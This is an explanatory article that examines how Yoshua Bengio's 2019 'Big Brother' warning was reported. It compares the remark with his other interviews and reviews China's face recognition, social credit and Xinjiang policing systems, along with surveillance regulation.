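# Yoshua Bengio's 2019 warning about China's use of AI for surveillance

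## The Bloomberg interview and its exact words

In early February 2019, the business news organisation Bloomberg published an interview with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He talked about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to watch and influence people, and called it "the 1984 Big Brother scenario". Futurism, a technology news site, and Fox News both reported the remark as a warning about China. Together they quote only five of his sentences, which are more general than the news stories about them.

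At the time of the interview, Bengio was 54 and a professor at the University of Montreal, where he had taught since 1993. He was also scientific director of Mila, Quebec's institute for AI research. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize, called Mila the largest academic centre for deep learning in the world; ACM (2019) counted 300 researchers and 35 faculty members there. In 2016 he had co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that turned AI research into applications for other firms. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Bengio's website now lists him as founder and scientific adviser of Mila, and as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to work on safer AI.

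### The technology he was talking about

Journalists often call Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the "godfathers" of deep learning, the practice of training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data to recognise patterns. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple computing elements that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one element affects the next.

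In deep learning, a programmer writes a learning procedure and supplies examples, such as the pixels of a photograph with the label "cat", instead of writing out the steps as in ordinary software. The network produces an answer, and the procedure compares it with the label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the weights capture whatever in the pixels goes with cats, so nobody has to write down what a cat looks like. The procedure doesn't depend on the pictures being of cats, so the same research can be used in a photo album or a police camera.

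Neural networks were out of fashion for a long time. According to ACM, by the early 2000s the three men were among a small group who had stuck with them despite the doubts of most of their colleagues. Powerful graphics chips and very large datasets then made the approach work.

Face recognition software identifies a person by comparing an image of a face with stored images. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that uses a deep network to turn a picture of a face into a point in an abstract space, where the distance between two points measures how alike the faces are. The researchers trained it on sets of three pictures, two of the same person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the weights until a face lay closer to the other picture of that person than to the picture of the stranger. To identify a new face, the software turns the image into a point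 and looks for the nearest stored point.

Each face took up only 128 bytes, so the records of 12 million people would fit into about 1.5 gigabytes. Storage is therefore no obstacle to keeping a whole city on file. On a widely used test, the system was 99.63% accurate at judging whether two photographs show the same person.

Picking one face out of millions is harder than comparing two photographs, but software also got much better at this before 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers and found that, between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software became 20 times better at finding a matching photograph in a database. With good portraits, the best algorithms could search a gallery of 12 million people with error rates below 0.2%. NIST attributed the gains to deep convolutional networks, a kind of neural network suited to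 images, which developers had either added to their older methods or used to replace them. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) gives a similar history of the research, in which one team trained a deep model on 4 million face images, the rest of the field followed, and accuracy passed 99.8% within three years.

These figures need some care, because street cameras seldom capture good portraits. NIST found that for at least a tenth of the images in its test, those that showed marked ageing or were of poor quality, the software often still picked the right person, but with a confidence score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide. Still, by the time Bengio spoke, a technique that had been a research curiosity in his youth could identify people by their faces, cheaply and in large numbers.

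Bengio helped create the general method behind modern face recognition, but it would be a stretch to say that he invented face recognition, and neither outlet says so. The convolutional network is LeCun's work, and Hinton and two students improved it in 2012. ACM's list of Bengio's own achievements includes nothing about faces. ACM credits him with combining neural networks and probabilistic models of sequences in the 1990s (AT&T and NCR used the result to read handwritten cheques), with a way of representing the meanings of words as points in a space of many dimensions, with an early form of the "attention" mechanism that improved machine translation, and with work on networks that generate images. His word representations resemble what the Google team did with faces, since in both cases the network learns a space in which similar items are close together.

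### The five sentences

Futurism and Fox News both took Bengio's words from Bloomberg, and the wording given here comes from those two outlets. *Godfather of Deep Learning*, Christian's report for Futurism, quotes "This is the 1984 Big Brother scenario" and then "I think it's becoming more and more scary." Fox News has the same two sentences, except that it puts the year in quotation marks as a book title. The match suggests that both outlets copied Bloomberg accurately, but it isn't independent evidence of what Bengio said.

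The book is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a 1949 novel about a totalitarian state called Oceania. Its leader is Big Brother, whose face appears on posters captioned "Big Brother is watching you", though the reader never learns whether he exists. Party members live with telescreens, two-way devices that broadcast propaganda and let the Thought Police look into the room. The Party rewrites the past so that nobody can check its claims, and by the end it has brought the hero to love Big Brother, not just obey him. In everyday English, "Big Brother" has come to stand for mass surveillance and the abuse of power in general.

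Bengio's exact meaning is therefore uncertain. By "Big Brother" he may have meant Orwell's whole totalitarian state, or only that there are too many cameras. The reporters' paraphrases lean towards the broader meaning, since both pair surveillance with something further. Christian wrote "surveil and manipulate", and Fox News wrote "surveil and control". The comparison is an understandable one for a specialist in machine learning. Orwell's telescreens need people to monitor them, and there are never enough people to watch everyone all the time. Facial recognition software removes that limit. But neither outlet quotes Bengio making this argument, and he may simply have chosen a familiar image.

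Bengio's third sentence is a demand: "The use of your face to track you should be highly regulated." Only Fox News prints it whole. Christian quotes just "highly regulated" and paraphrases the rest, after first noting that Amazon and other American companies also sell face recognition. The full quotation is more useful because it shows that Bengio wanted governments to regulate the use of faces for tracking, which is narrower than face recognition as a whole. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face would presumably fall outside the demand, or at least outside its main point. He also says "your face", addressing readers who mostly did not live in China.

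In the last two sentences, Bengio says that technology, "outside of other influences, just leads to more concentration of power and wealth", and that this is bad for democracy, social justice and the well-being of most people. Concentration of power means that a state, a company or a single person gains a large share of economic, political or military control. Bengio does not say which of these he has in mind, but the mention of wealth suggests that he was thinking of companies at least as much as governments. The phrase "outside of other influences" makes his claim conditional. He expects power to concentrate if nothing counteracts it, and he calls for regulation to do so.

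Christian introduces these lines by calling Bengio "strikingly pessimistic" about the role of technology in the future. That seems too strong. According to Fox News, Bengio also said that there are many ways to use technological advances for good, and that governments need to be smart about reducing the risks of AI and robotics. He was worried, but he had not given up, since he thought the outcome depended on what governments do.

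### Where China comes in

The word "China" appears in none of the five sentences and comes only from the reporters' paraphrases. Christian writes that Bengio was anxious about how China "is using" deep learning on large populations, and that its use of face recognition troubled him in particular. Fox News opens with a scientist "sounding the alarm about its potential for misuse by China", but its next sentence, which says what he feared, doesn't mention the country. The two paraphrases differ on whether China is already doing what worried Bengio or might do it.

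Fox News then describes public cameras with face recognition, an app that tells people when they are near someone in debt, and a credit platform that keeps some travellers off trains and planes. It credits Bloomberg for the information about the cameras and hedges part of the rest with "reportedly". It attributes none of this to Bengio. He may have discussed these systems with the interviewer, or he may have heard of them only in outline. His expertise was in neural networks, not Chinese policing. Judging whether the description fits requires looking at the systems themselves.

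The headline over Christian's report, "China's AI Tech Is '1984 Big Brother'", goes further than either paraphrase. Bengio did say the three words in the inner quotation marks, but Futurism supplied the rest, including the subject and the verb, and dropped his word "scenario". A scenario is a way things could go, or a pattern that events seem to be following, and that reading suits Bengio's next sentence, about things "becoming" scarier. By using "is" instead, the headline presents his comparison as a judgment on the present state of one country.

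Bengio was probably talking about China, although the quoted words do not name it. People in interviews rarely repeat the subject of the question. The "this" in "This is the 1984 Big Brother scenario" must refer to something that he or the interviewer had just mentioned, and two newsrooms both took it to mean China's use of AI. He may also have named the country in a sentence that neither newsroom quoted.

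The quotations alone don't establish that Bengio warned about China's use of AI for surveillance. A writer can safely say that he warned about surveillance in an interview that reporters understood to be about China, but can't safely put "China" inside the quotation marks or credit him with the headline. The difference matters because two of his points, on tracking people by their faces and on the concentration of power, apply as worded to any country, and a version of the interview that is only about China loses them.

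### Before the Turing Award

Bengio gave the Bloomberg interview more than seven weeks before he was named a Turing Award winner, so it is wrong to describe it, as is common, as an interview with a Turing Award winner, or even as one he gave on the occasion of the prize. ACM named Bengio, Hinton and LeCun as the winners on 27 March 2019. *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), a notice from LeCun's employer, Meta Research, has the same date and describes the announcement as made "today".

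Bengio did not yet know that he would receive the Turing Award when he spoke to Bloomberg in early February or shortly before. In June he told the technology publication Synced that the ACM had telephoned him with the news three weeks before the public announcement and told him to share it only with his family (*Yoshua Bengio on the Turing Award, AI Trends*, 2019). The announcement came on 27 March, so the call came around 6 March.

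The two news reports fit this order of events. Neither mentions the award, and after March a reporter would almost certainly have mentioned it, as the quickest way to show readers why Bengio's opinion counted. Christian uses the "godfathers" label for that purpose, and Fox News calls Bengio a leading thinker because of his work in deep learning. The Fox News report also links to two other stories from that time. One is about San Francisco possibly becoming the first American city to ban face recognition, a proposal that reached the city's legislators at the end of January 2019 and passed in May. The other is about Apple's anger over a Facebook phone app, a dispute that also broke out in the last days of January.

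The mistake is easy to make because the ACM announces each year's Turing Award the following spring. Bengio's award is dated 2018, but he did not yet have it in February 2019. He and the other winners collected theirs at a banquet in San Francisco on 15 June, the date that ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) had given in advance.

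## What he said in his other interviews of the time

At least six other interviews with Bengio appeared between November 2018 and June 2019. In every one he talked about killer robots, meaning weapons that select and kill people without a human making the decision. He named surveillance as a danger in two of them, and tied it to China in one. Coverage of the Bloomberg interview could easily give the impression that he saw Chinese surveillance as the greatest danger AI posed in 2019, but his other interviews don't support that.

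Counting like this is a crude test because interviewers choose the questions. If a journalist asks about the army, the answer will be about weapons. The best evidence comes from the two times someone simply asked Bengio what there was to worry about.

### Two interviews from November 2018

In *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2018) asked Bengio what he thought of the idea that countries are in an AI race that one of them must win. Bengio said he didn't like it and, as a scientist, would rather think about how to build smarter machines and use them for the well-being of as many people as possible. The institute Mila's notice of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI* (2018), includes the summary that he "wants to stop talk of an AI arms race".

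The technology discussion site Slashdot reprinted more of the conversation in *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI*. Knight asked whether a few companies, in the West "and perhaps China", might come to dominate the field. Bengio thought so, because the best students want to work at the best companies, which already have more money and data than anyone else. He said AI research therefore tends to concentrate power if left to itself, which he called dangerous "even in a democracy". He did not mention China in his answer. His later remark to Bloomberg about power and wealth makes nearly the same point, and this earlier version makes it more likely that he had companies in mind there too.

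Knight then asked about military uses of AI. Bengio said he was firmly against them, but quickly narrowed this to weapons that target humans. He wanted laws and treaties that would make such weapons shameful to own. He answered the objection that some rogue country would build them anyway by saying that other countries could build defences that shoot down drones.

The writer Martin Ford interviewed Bengio for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with AI researchers that came out the same month. After they had discussed jobs, Ford asked what else people should worry about. Bengio began with killer robots. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on them, and he said KAIST had since promised to avoid military systems without a human in the loop. When Ford asked about dangers outside the military, Bengio named the use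 of AI in advertising and political persuasion. He had in mind Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Later he added biased data, which can reinforce discrimination. He dismissed superintelligent machines as science fiction and complained that fears of them distracted people from problems that governments could act on now.

Surveillance came up only when Ford asked about competition with China. Bengio said that Chinese investment in AI didn't bother him as a scientist, since everybody would benefit from the progress. But he found it "scary" that the Chinese government might use the technology for military purposes or internal policing. With systems that recognise faces and track people, he said, "you can build a Big Brother society in just a few years". He called this a danger to democracy around the world, and added that it could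 also happen in liberal democracies that slip towards autocratic rule.

In this answer, Bengio himself connects China with Big Brother and face recognition, which makes it much more probable that he was talking about China when he used the image again in February. The answer also clarifies what he meant by Big Brother, which the Bloomberg quotations leave open too. He was describing a state that can identify people by their faces and follow them, and he thought existing science was enough to build such a system. But he told Ford only what the Chinese government was "potentially" doing and what somebody could build in a few years, not that China had already built it.

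The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, so he must have spoken to Ford between then and November. He made the comparison at least a few months before Bloomberg printed it, so he can't have been reacting to the news of early 2019 either.

Bengio's worry about surveillance may have been fairly recent. The forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes an interview from around the start of 2016, in which he said he was more worried about the misuse of AI than about computers taking over the world. His examples were bad military uses, manipulation through clever advertising and the loss of jobs. By 2018 he had added surveillance to these three, which he still described in much the same way.

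Surveillance also features in the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten ethical principles for AI. Bengio sat on its steering committee, and about 500 people attended the signing on 4 December 2018, according to Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration why we must develop AI responsibly*. Under the principle of respect for autonomy, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* rules out using AI to impose a way of life on people through "oppressive surveillance and evaluation or incentive mechanisms". This wording comes close to describing China's social credit schemes, the records, blacklists and local programmes that reward or penalise conduct. But the principle does not mention any country, and a company that scored its customers in the same way would also break it.

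### The Nature interview

Bengio came closest to calling surveillance the leading danger in a conversation with the scientific journal *Nature*. It took place in January 2019, shortly before the Bloomberg interview, and *Nature* published it on 4 April. The wording here comes from a report by Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

Bengio said that "what is most concerning is not happening in broad daylight" but in military laboratories, in security organisations and "in private companies providing services to governments or the police". Common Dreams lists two worries, killer drones and surveillance, which authoritarian governments can abuse. Bengio also said that people in power can use AI to keep and increase their power, and that AI can worsen racial and gender discrimination. He wanted a government or international framework to hold AI in check, and said that "self-regulation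 is not going to work".

Bengio himself uses the superlative in the first of these quotations, and he applies it to both weapons and surveillance. The Common Dreams account lists weapons first and doesn't mention China, though "authoritarian governments" certainly includes China's. So in the winter of 2019 Bengio did regard surveillance by such governments as one of the worst uses of AI. The stronger claim would be true only if he had ranked surveillance above weapons and singled out China, and he did neither.

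### After the Turing Award

The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019) appeared on 29 March, two days after the ACM announced the Turing Award. The profile opens with the fear of killer robots in the wrong hands, and Bengio supports an international treaty to ban them. He calls the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine turns on its maker, "ridiculous" because he thinks people who imagine it are projecting their own psychology onto machines. The reporter credits his research with helping to make face recognition possible but doesn't ask who uses it or for what, and neither China nor surveillance comes up as a danger.

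This omission doesn't show much, since most of the profile is about his life and the reporter chose what to include. But the profile came out less than two months after the Bloomberg interview, and it would probably have mentioned a campaign against Chinese surveillance if Bengio had been waging one at the time.

That spring, Bengio was one of about 25 researchers who published a letter asking Amazon to stop selling its face recognition software, Rekognition, to law enforcement agencies. Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* dates the letter to 3 April. According to GeekWire, police had used the software in Orlando and in the suburbs of Portland, Oregon.

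The dispute had begun with an audit by the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They found that Rekognition mistook dark-skinned women for men 31% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*. Two Amazon executives rejected the result, arguing in part that guessing the sex of a face (facial analysis) relies on completely different technology from matching a face to a name. The signatories answered that many specialists regard the two as closely related, and that bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. They also warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's answer more than it deserves.

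These complaints are about the software's mistakes. A perfectly accurate Rekognition would resolve them but would make the fear of Big Brother worse. The letter covers that fear too, because the signatories also objected that no law or required standard ensured that police would use Rekognition without infringing civil liberties. They wanted the sales to stop until legislation and safeguards existed. This is very close to the regulation that Bengio had called for in the Bloomberg interview, though the police in question here were in Florida and Oregon.

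GeekWire describes Bengio as an adviser to Microsoft, which competed with Amazon in this market and was calling for federal regulation. This possible conflict of interest probably matters little, because the signatories also included employees of Google and Facebook and a former principal scientist at Amazon, and the letter fits what Bengio had already said to *Nature* and Bloomberg.

### Asked what concerned him most

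Toshie Takahashi, who was doing cross-cultural research on AI, asked Bengio most directly about his concerns during a visit to Mila on 7 June 2019. In *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, Takahashi (2019) asked him for the biggest opportunities and risks, and then what concerned him most. He said it was "a threat to democracy" and to the stability of society. The causes he gave were killer drones, political advertising and the influence that money can buy on social networks, the concentration of power in a few people, companies or countries, and unrest from rapid automation; he didn't mention surveillance.

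If Bengio had believed surveillance to be the leading danger of AI, he would surely have named it in answer to this question, four months after talking about Big Brother. He had answered Ford's open question in the same way, naming weapons first and manipulation second, and leaving out surveillance until Ford mentioned China. Surveillance was still somewhere on his mind. The threat to democracy he mentioned may have covered it, as he had told Ford it did, and he introduced his examples with "things like", so he wasn't offering a complete list.

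Takahashi also brought up China, saying that people worried about it and about big technology companies because they held so much data and could do what they wanted with it. Bengio replied that they probably also wanted the world to see them as responsible, and that discussion could improve their behaviour. He later said that many people found it difficult to trust China's political system to behave responsibly. He immediately added that this was true of many governments, and gave US conduct on climate change as an example. He said, "I think we should not pit countries against each other."

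### The partnership with Didi

Six days after that conversation, Mila signed a research agreement with Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Mila's announcement (2019), which Didi supplied, put the company's registered users at over 550 million. The agreement covered deep learning, reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and error), intelligent driving, and exchanges of staff and training. Bengio called Didi Mila's "first and only Chinese partner" since the institute had moved into its new building in January. The previous November, *U of T forges strategic partnership with world's largest ride-hailing company* (University of Toronto, 2018) had reported that the university also had a memorandum of understanding with Didi.

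In Mila's announcement, Bengio justified the partnership on scientific grounds, saying Didi was up to date with research and was already doing things many companies hadn't thought of. He gave Synced a political reason, calling the tension between China and the West "very unfortunate" because problems such as climate change and killer drones need international treaties, and hostility makes treaties harder to get. He said Mila was betting that relations would improve. The partnership was "only one small gesture", but he thought governments might notice if enough organisations did the same.

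His remarks to Takahashi help explain why he cared so much about this. He complained that United Nations committees often decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. By that reasoning, a ban on killer robots needs China's agreement, and cutting off Chinese researchers is a poor way to get it.

Bengio called state surveillance Orwellian in February and signed up a Chinese partner in June. The two are consistent in principle, though they may not seem so, because he objected to a particular use of AI, by any government, and software that helps to drive a car or dispatch a taxi doesn't track dissidents. He had also told Ford before the Bloomberg interview that Chinese research was welcome.

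Bengio told Takahashi that learning algorithms are generic, like addition, which is the same in Japan as in Canada. A method that Mila developed with Didi for traffic could therefore serve other purposes, though academic laboratories publish most of their methods, and the Chinese police could read them without any partnership. Didi's data is a more serious matter, because a ride-hailing service has to know where its passengers get in and out, and with hundreds of millions of users this adds up to a very large record of people's movements. In January Bengio had said that private companies serving governments or the police were among his chief worries. He didn't discuss with Synced whether Didi was one of them, and Mila's announcement sets no limits on what Didi may do with the results.

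## What China's surveillance systems did, and how well the description fits

In early 2019, "Big Brother" was a fair description of Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where the police ran a data system that covered almost everyone. The description fitted the rest of the country less well, because local governments had bought huge numbers of cameras but only partly connected them, and it hardly fitted social credit.

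Fox News described three Chinese systems alongside Bengio's words, and only the public cameras clearly need AI. The debtor app would work with only a list of debtors and their locations. The credit platform is a shared database, and an ordinary program can check a traveller's name against a list.

### How a camera finds a wanted person

A street camera that searches for wanted people has to compare each passer-by's face with everyone on a watch list, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner compares the face in front of it with a single stored face. China's current rules on facial recognition, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), call the camera's kind of search a "one-to-many" comparison.

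Like Google's FaceNet, the software looks for the stored face nearest to the new one. If the distance between the two is below a limit the operator has chosen, the software alerts an officer.

Even a very accurate system produces many false alerts when it searches a crowd. Suppose, for illustration, that a city's cameras capture a million faces in a day, and 100 of them belong to people on the watch list. If the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand and spots 90 of the 100 wanted people, the police get about 1,000 false alerts and 90 correct ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

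A longer watch list produces more false alerts, because each face is compared with more people. If the chance of a false match is one in a million for each comparison, and the list has 10,000 names, then about one innocent face in a hundred will set off an alert, or 10,000 a day. The operator can require a closer match, but then the software misses more of the people on the list. Unless the police are willing to stop many innocent people, they need officers to check the alerts.

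A checkpoint avoids most of these errors because people have to show an identity card, and the software only has to decide whether the face matches the card. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), a feature in an online magazine about China, begins with Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from one of China's Muslim minorities. In the summer of 2019 she scanned her card at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm went off, and guards pulled her aside. She remembered too late that outside her own police precinct she was supposed to fool the guards by acting like a rich student from the Han majority who had forgotten her card. The alarm probably came from a police record attached to her card number, and the face scan only confirmed that the card was hers.

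### Cameras across the country

Purchase records give the best overall picture of the cameras. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents dating from 2004 to May 2020. Officials were buying surveillance equipment everywhere from the most crowded cities to tiny villages. ChinaFile called the coordination of these devices "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain, but it also found that surveillance in China was on a dramatically different scale than elsewhere.

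Procurement notices show what officials wanted to buy, which can differ a good deal from what works. Some of the orders were very large. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a face recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

Unlike this patchwork, the telescreens in Orwell's novel have a single watcher, but they work largely because nobody knows when the Thought Police are looking. Somebody walking under a Chinese street camera can't tell whether it is connected to anything either. The title of ChinaFile's feature, a quotation, suggests that at least some people changed their behaviour just because the cameras were there.

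### Social credit

In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Horsley quotes the speech and answers that the system doesn't exist as people outside China usually describe it. No national score ranks every citizen, and most people who had never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defied a court were unlikely to be in the database.

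Government departments and courts keep records of whether companies and individuals obey regulations and court judgments, and they share these records with one another. They put serious offenders on blacklists, which are published on the Credit China website. Departments also agree to penalise each other's offenders. Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, gives the example of a company that sold tainted food and may therefore have trouble getting permission to trade securities.

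The travel bans come almost entirely from the courts' blacklist, which names people who refuse to obey a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's credit system stops the sale of over 26 million plane and train tickets*, the authorities had classed 13.49 million people as untrustworthy by the end of March 2019. That is about 1% of the population.

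Some cities did try to score their residents. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, cites Suining, which reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government or for online comments, and Rongcheng, which deducted them for littering or jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these trials, and by 2019 the central government had declared that scores could not be used to punish anyone. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards. Brussee compares the remaining schemes to airline loyalty programmes.

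The technology behind all this was often old. Brussee told The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers* podcast that he had seen his first fax machine because of social credit. Social credit records cover people's dealings with the government and don't include the data that online shops and social networks hold about their users.

Foreign news reports got basic facts wrong in the same month as the Bloomberg interview. In a report for Fortune, *China Banned 23 Million People From Traveling Last Year*, Reisinger (2019) attributed the bans to low social credit scores. The number combines 17.5 million refusals to sell plane tickets with 5.5 million refusals to sell train tickets. But Cui (2019), in the state-run China Daily, gives almost the same totals for October 2013 to December 2018. Fortune had counted refusals as people, reported five years of refusals as one year's, and blamed a score that didn't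 exist. An Associated Press report published by WHYY, *China bars millions from travel for ‘social credit’ offenses*, also dated the refusals to "last year", so the official announcement may have been unclear.

The government says it is acting because the public resents fraud and wants something done about it. Guo Weimin, a spokesman for China's top political advisory body, told reporters in March 2019 that the goal was to make it "difficult for those with no credibility to move a single step". That aim is harsh even for a system that mostly punishes people who ignore the courts. Horsley reports that officials didn't always tell people they were on a list or give them a chance to object, and that one student wrongly lost a university place because his father hadn't repaid a loan. These are serious injustices, but they come from a clumsy bureaucracy that is nearly the opposite of Big Brother,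 because it often knows too little about the people it punishes.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention and forced political indoctrination. In 2019 the campaign group Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that up to a million people were in camps. Police in the region use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that gathers data about people and tells officers whom to investigate.

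Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines the phone app that connects officers to this platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could then rebuild many of the app's screens and read the instructions on them. They had no password, so they couldn't log in, and never saw the central system.

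The app prompts officers to record a person's height, blood type, political affiliation and car colour. It lists 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and lists 36 types of people who need special attention. The central system follows the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and takes in data from checkpoints and from cameras, some of which can recognise faces. It flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else or leave their home area without permission. An officer must then investigate and report back. People who often avoid the front door also count as suspicious, and officers must look into the relatives of anybody who gets a new phone number.

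Little of this surveillance seems to rely on AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform ran on simple rules, such as having an officer investigate any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The app's working face recognition only checks whether a face matches the photograph on an identity document, or whether two photographs match. The central system may use more advanced methods, but the researchers couldn't tell. People collected much of the data. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes in the region regularly, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the work the platform required.

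The Chinese government calls its measures in Xinjiang a fight against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Human Rights Watch reports this defence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, and the government's statement in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in five years. But Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that a person can break it by growing an "abnormal" beard, and most of the behaviour that the platform flags has no clear link to violence. The word "terrorism" seems to appear on only one page of the app.

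Human Rights Watch campaigns against the Chinese government's policies in Xinjiang, so its interpretation isn't neutral. But it published its screenshots, and the instructions in them are hard to explain away. They show a state that treats ordinary private life as evidence, which is what people usually mean by "Big Brother", so Bengio's comparison holds here. However, his own field, deep learning, had supplied only part of the technology, and perhaps not the most important part.

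### Face recognition and protest

The app shows what the police wanted to know, but not whether AI makes a government harder to oppose. Beraja and three other economists tried to measure that across China by combining 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face recognition companies.

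They found that police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to find out whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. They checked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places where the police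 already had more face recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no difference either, which is evidence against the idea that well-run or technically advanced places simply have fewer protests.

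This is better evidence that face recognition helps the Chinese state suppress protest than any number of procurement notices. It isn't conclusive, because police forces didn't buy AI at random, even though the weather was random. Those that bought a lot of it may have become more repressive in other ways at the same time, and the economists could check only some of these, such as police hiring. The effect of AI without cameras is also statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the calculation includes all the economic and population controls, but not in the simplest version. Beraja and colleagues say that they don't consider AI the main source of China's political stability.

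They also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Bengio had told Bloomberg that more powerful technology concentrates power, and in China, government contracts meant to control unrest also funded the development of more powerful technology.

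### The spread to other countries

Other governments were buying similar tools. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), an index for the Carnegie Endowment research institute, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Advanced democracies were more likely to have it (51%) than closed autocracies (37%). Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. The French city of Marseille, for example, worked with the Chinese company ZTE on a network of nearly a thousand cameras.

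By 2022 the count had risen to 97 countries, 52 of them democracies (Feldstein 2022, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*). Some of the increase may be because the later count also includes software that monitors social media.

The index records only whether a country has such a system, so a democracy with one face recognition project counts the same as China. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, argues that the index misjudges how much more heavily China uses the technology. Feldstein had warned that the index doesn't measure how much a government uses these tools or separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. He also thought autocratic governments were more likely to abuse the tools.

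Buying the equipment doesn't guarantee results either. Feldstein cites Lahore, Pakistan, where the government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016 and crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed level over the next few years. The index supports Bengio's worry that any country could track people by their faces, but it doesn't show that democracies were doing what the police did in Xinjiang.

### New rules and newer cameras

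Bengio had asked for strict regulation of face tracking, and China has had detailed rules on face recognition since June 2025. Xinhua, the state news agency, said in *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) that the rules were meant to standardise the use of the technology and protect people's rights over their personal information. The State Council, China's cabinet, described its regulations on public security cameras, in force since April 2025, in similar terms.

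The face recognition rules require anyone who uses the technology to have a specific purpose and a real need for it. If the use depends on consent, people can withdraw it. A business generally can't make a face scan the only way to prove identity, and an organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The rules also ban face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets.

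The rules give Chinese shoppers some real protection from shops and apps, but they do much less to restrain the state, and they give Uyghurs at checkpoints very little protection. Equipment in public places must be "necessary to maintain public security" and have clear signs, but the rules contain nothing about warrants or about who may go on a watch list. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued them jointly with the internet regulator, and the police help to enforce them. Several of the protections do not apply where another law provides otherwise, and research and the training of algorithms are exempt altogether. According to *China* (2025), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the final version changed the 2023 draft partly to avoid "excessive regulatory restraints".

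The mainland's rules don't cover Hong Kong, where police switched on face recognition across the city's SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists its uses as monitoring crowds, reading licence plates and tracking criminal suspects. In the state-run Global Times, Zhao's *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026) reports police assurances that officers will review whatever the software flags and that the force will keep personal data for no more than six months. The police also list national security among the network's purposes. Human review is a sensible way to catch false matches, but it doesn't help a peaceful critic whom the software has identified correctly.

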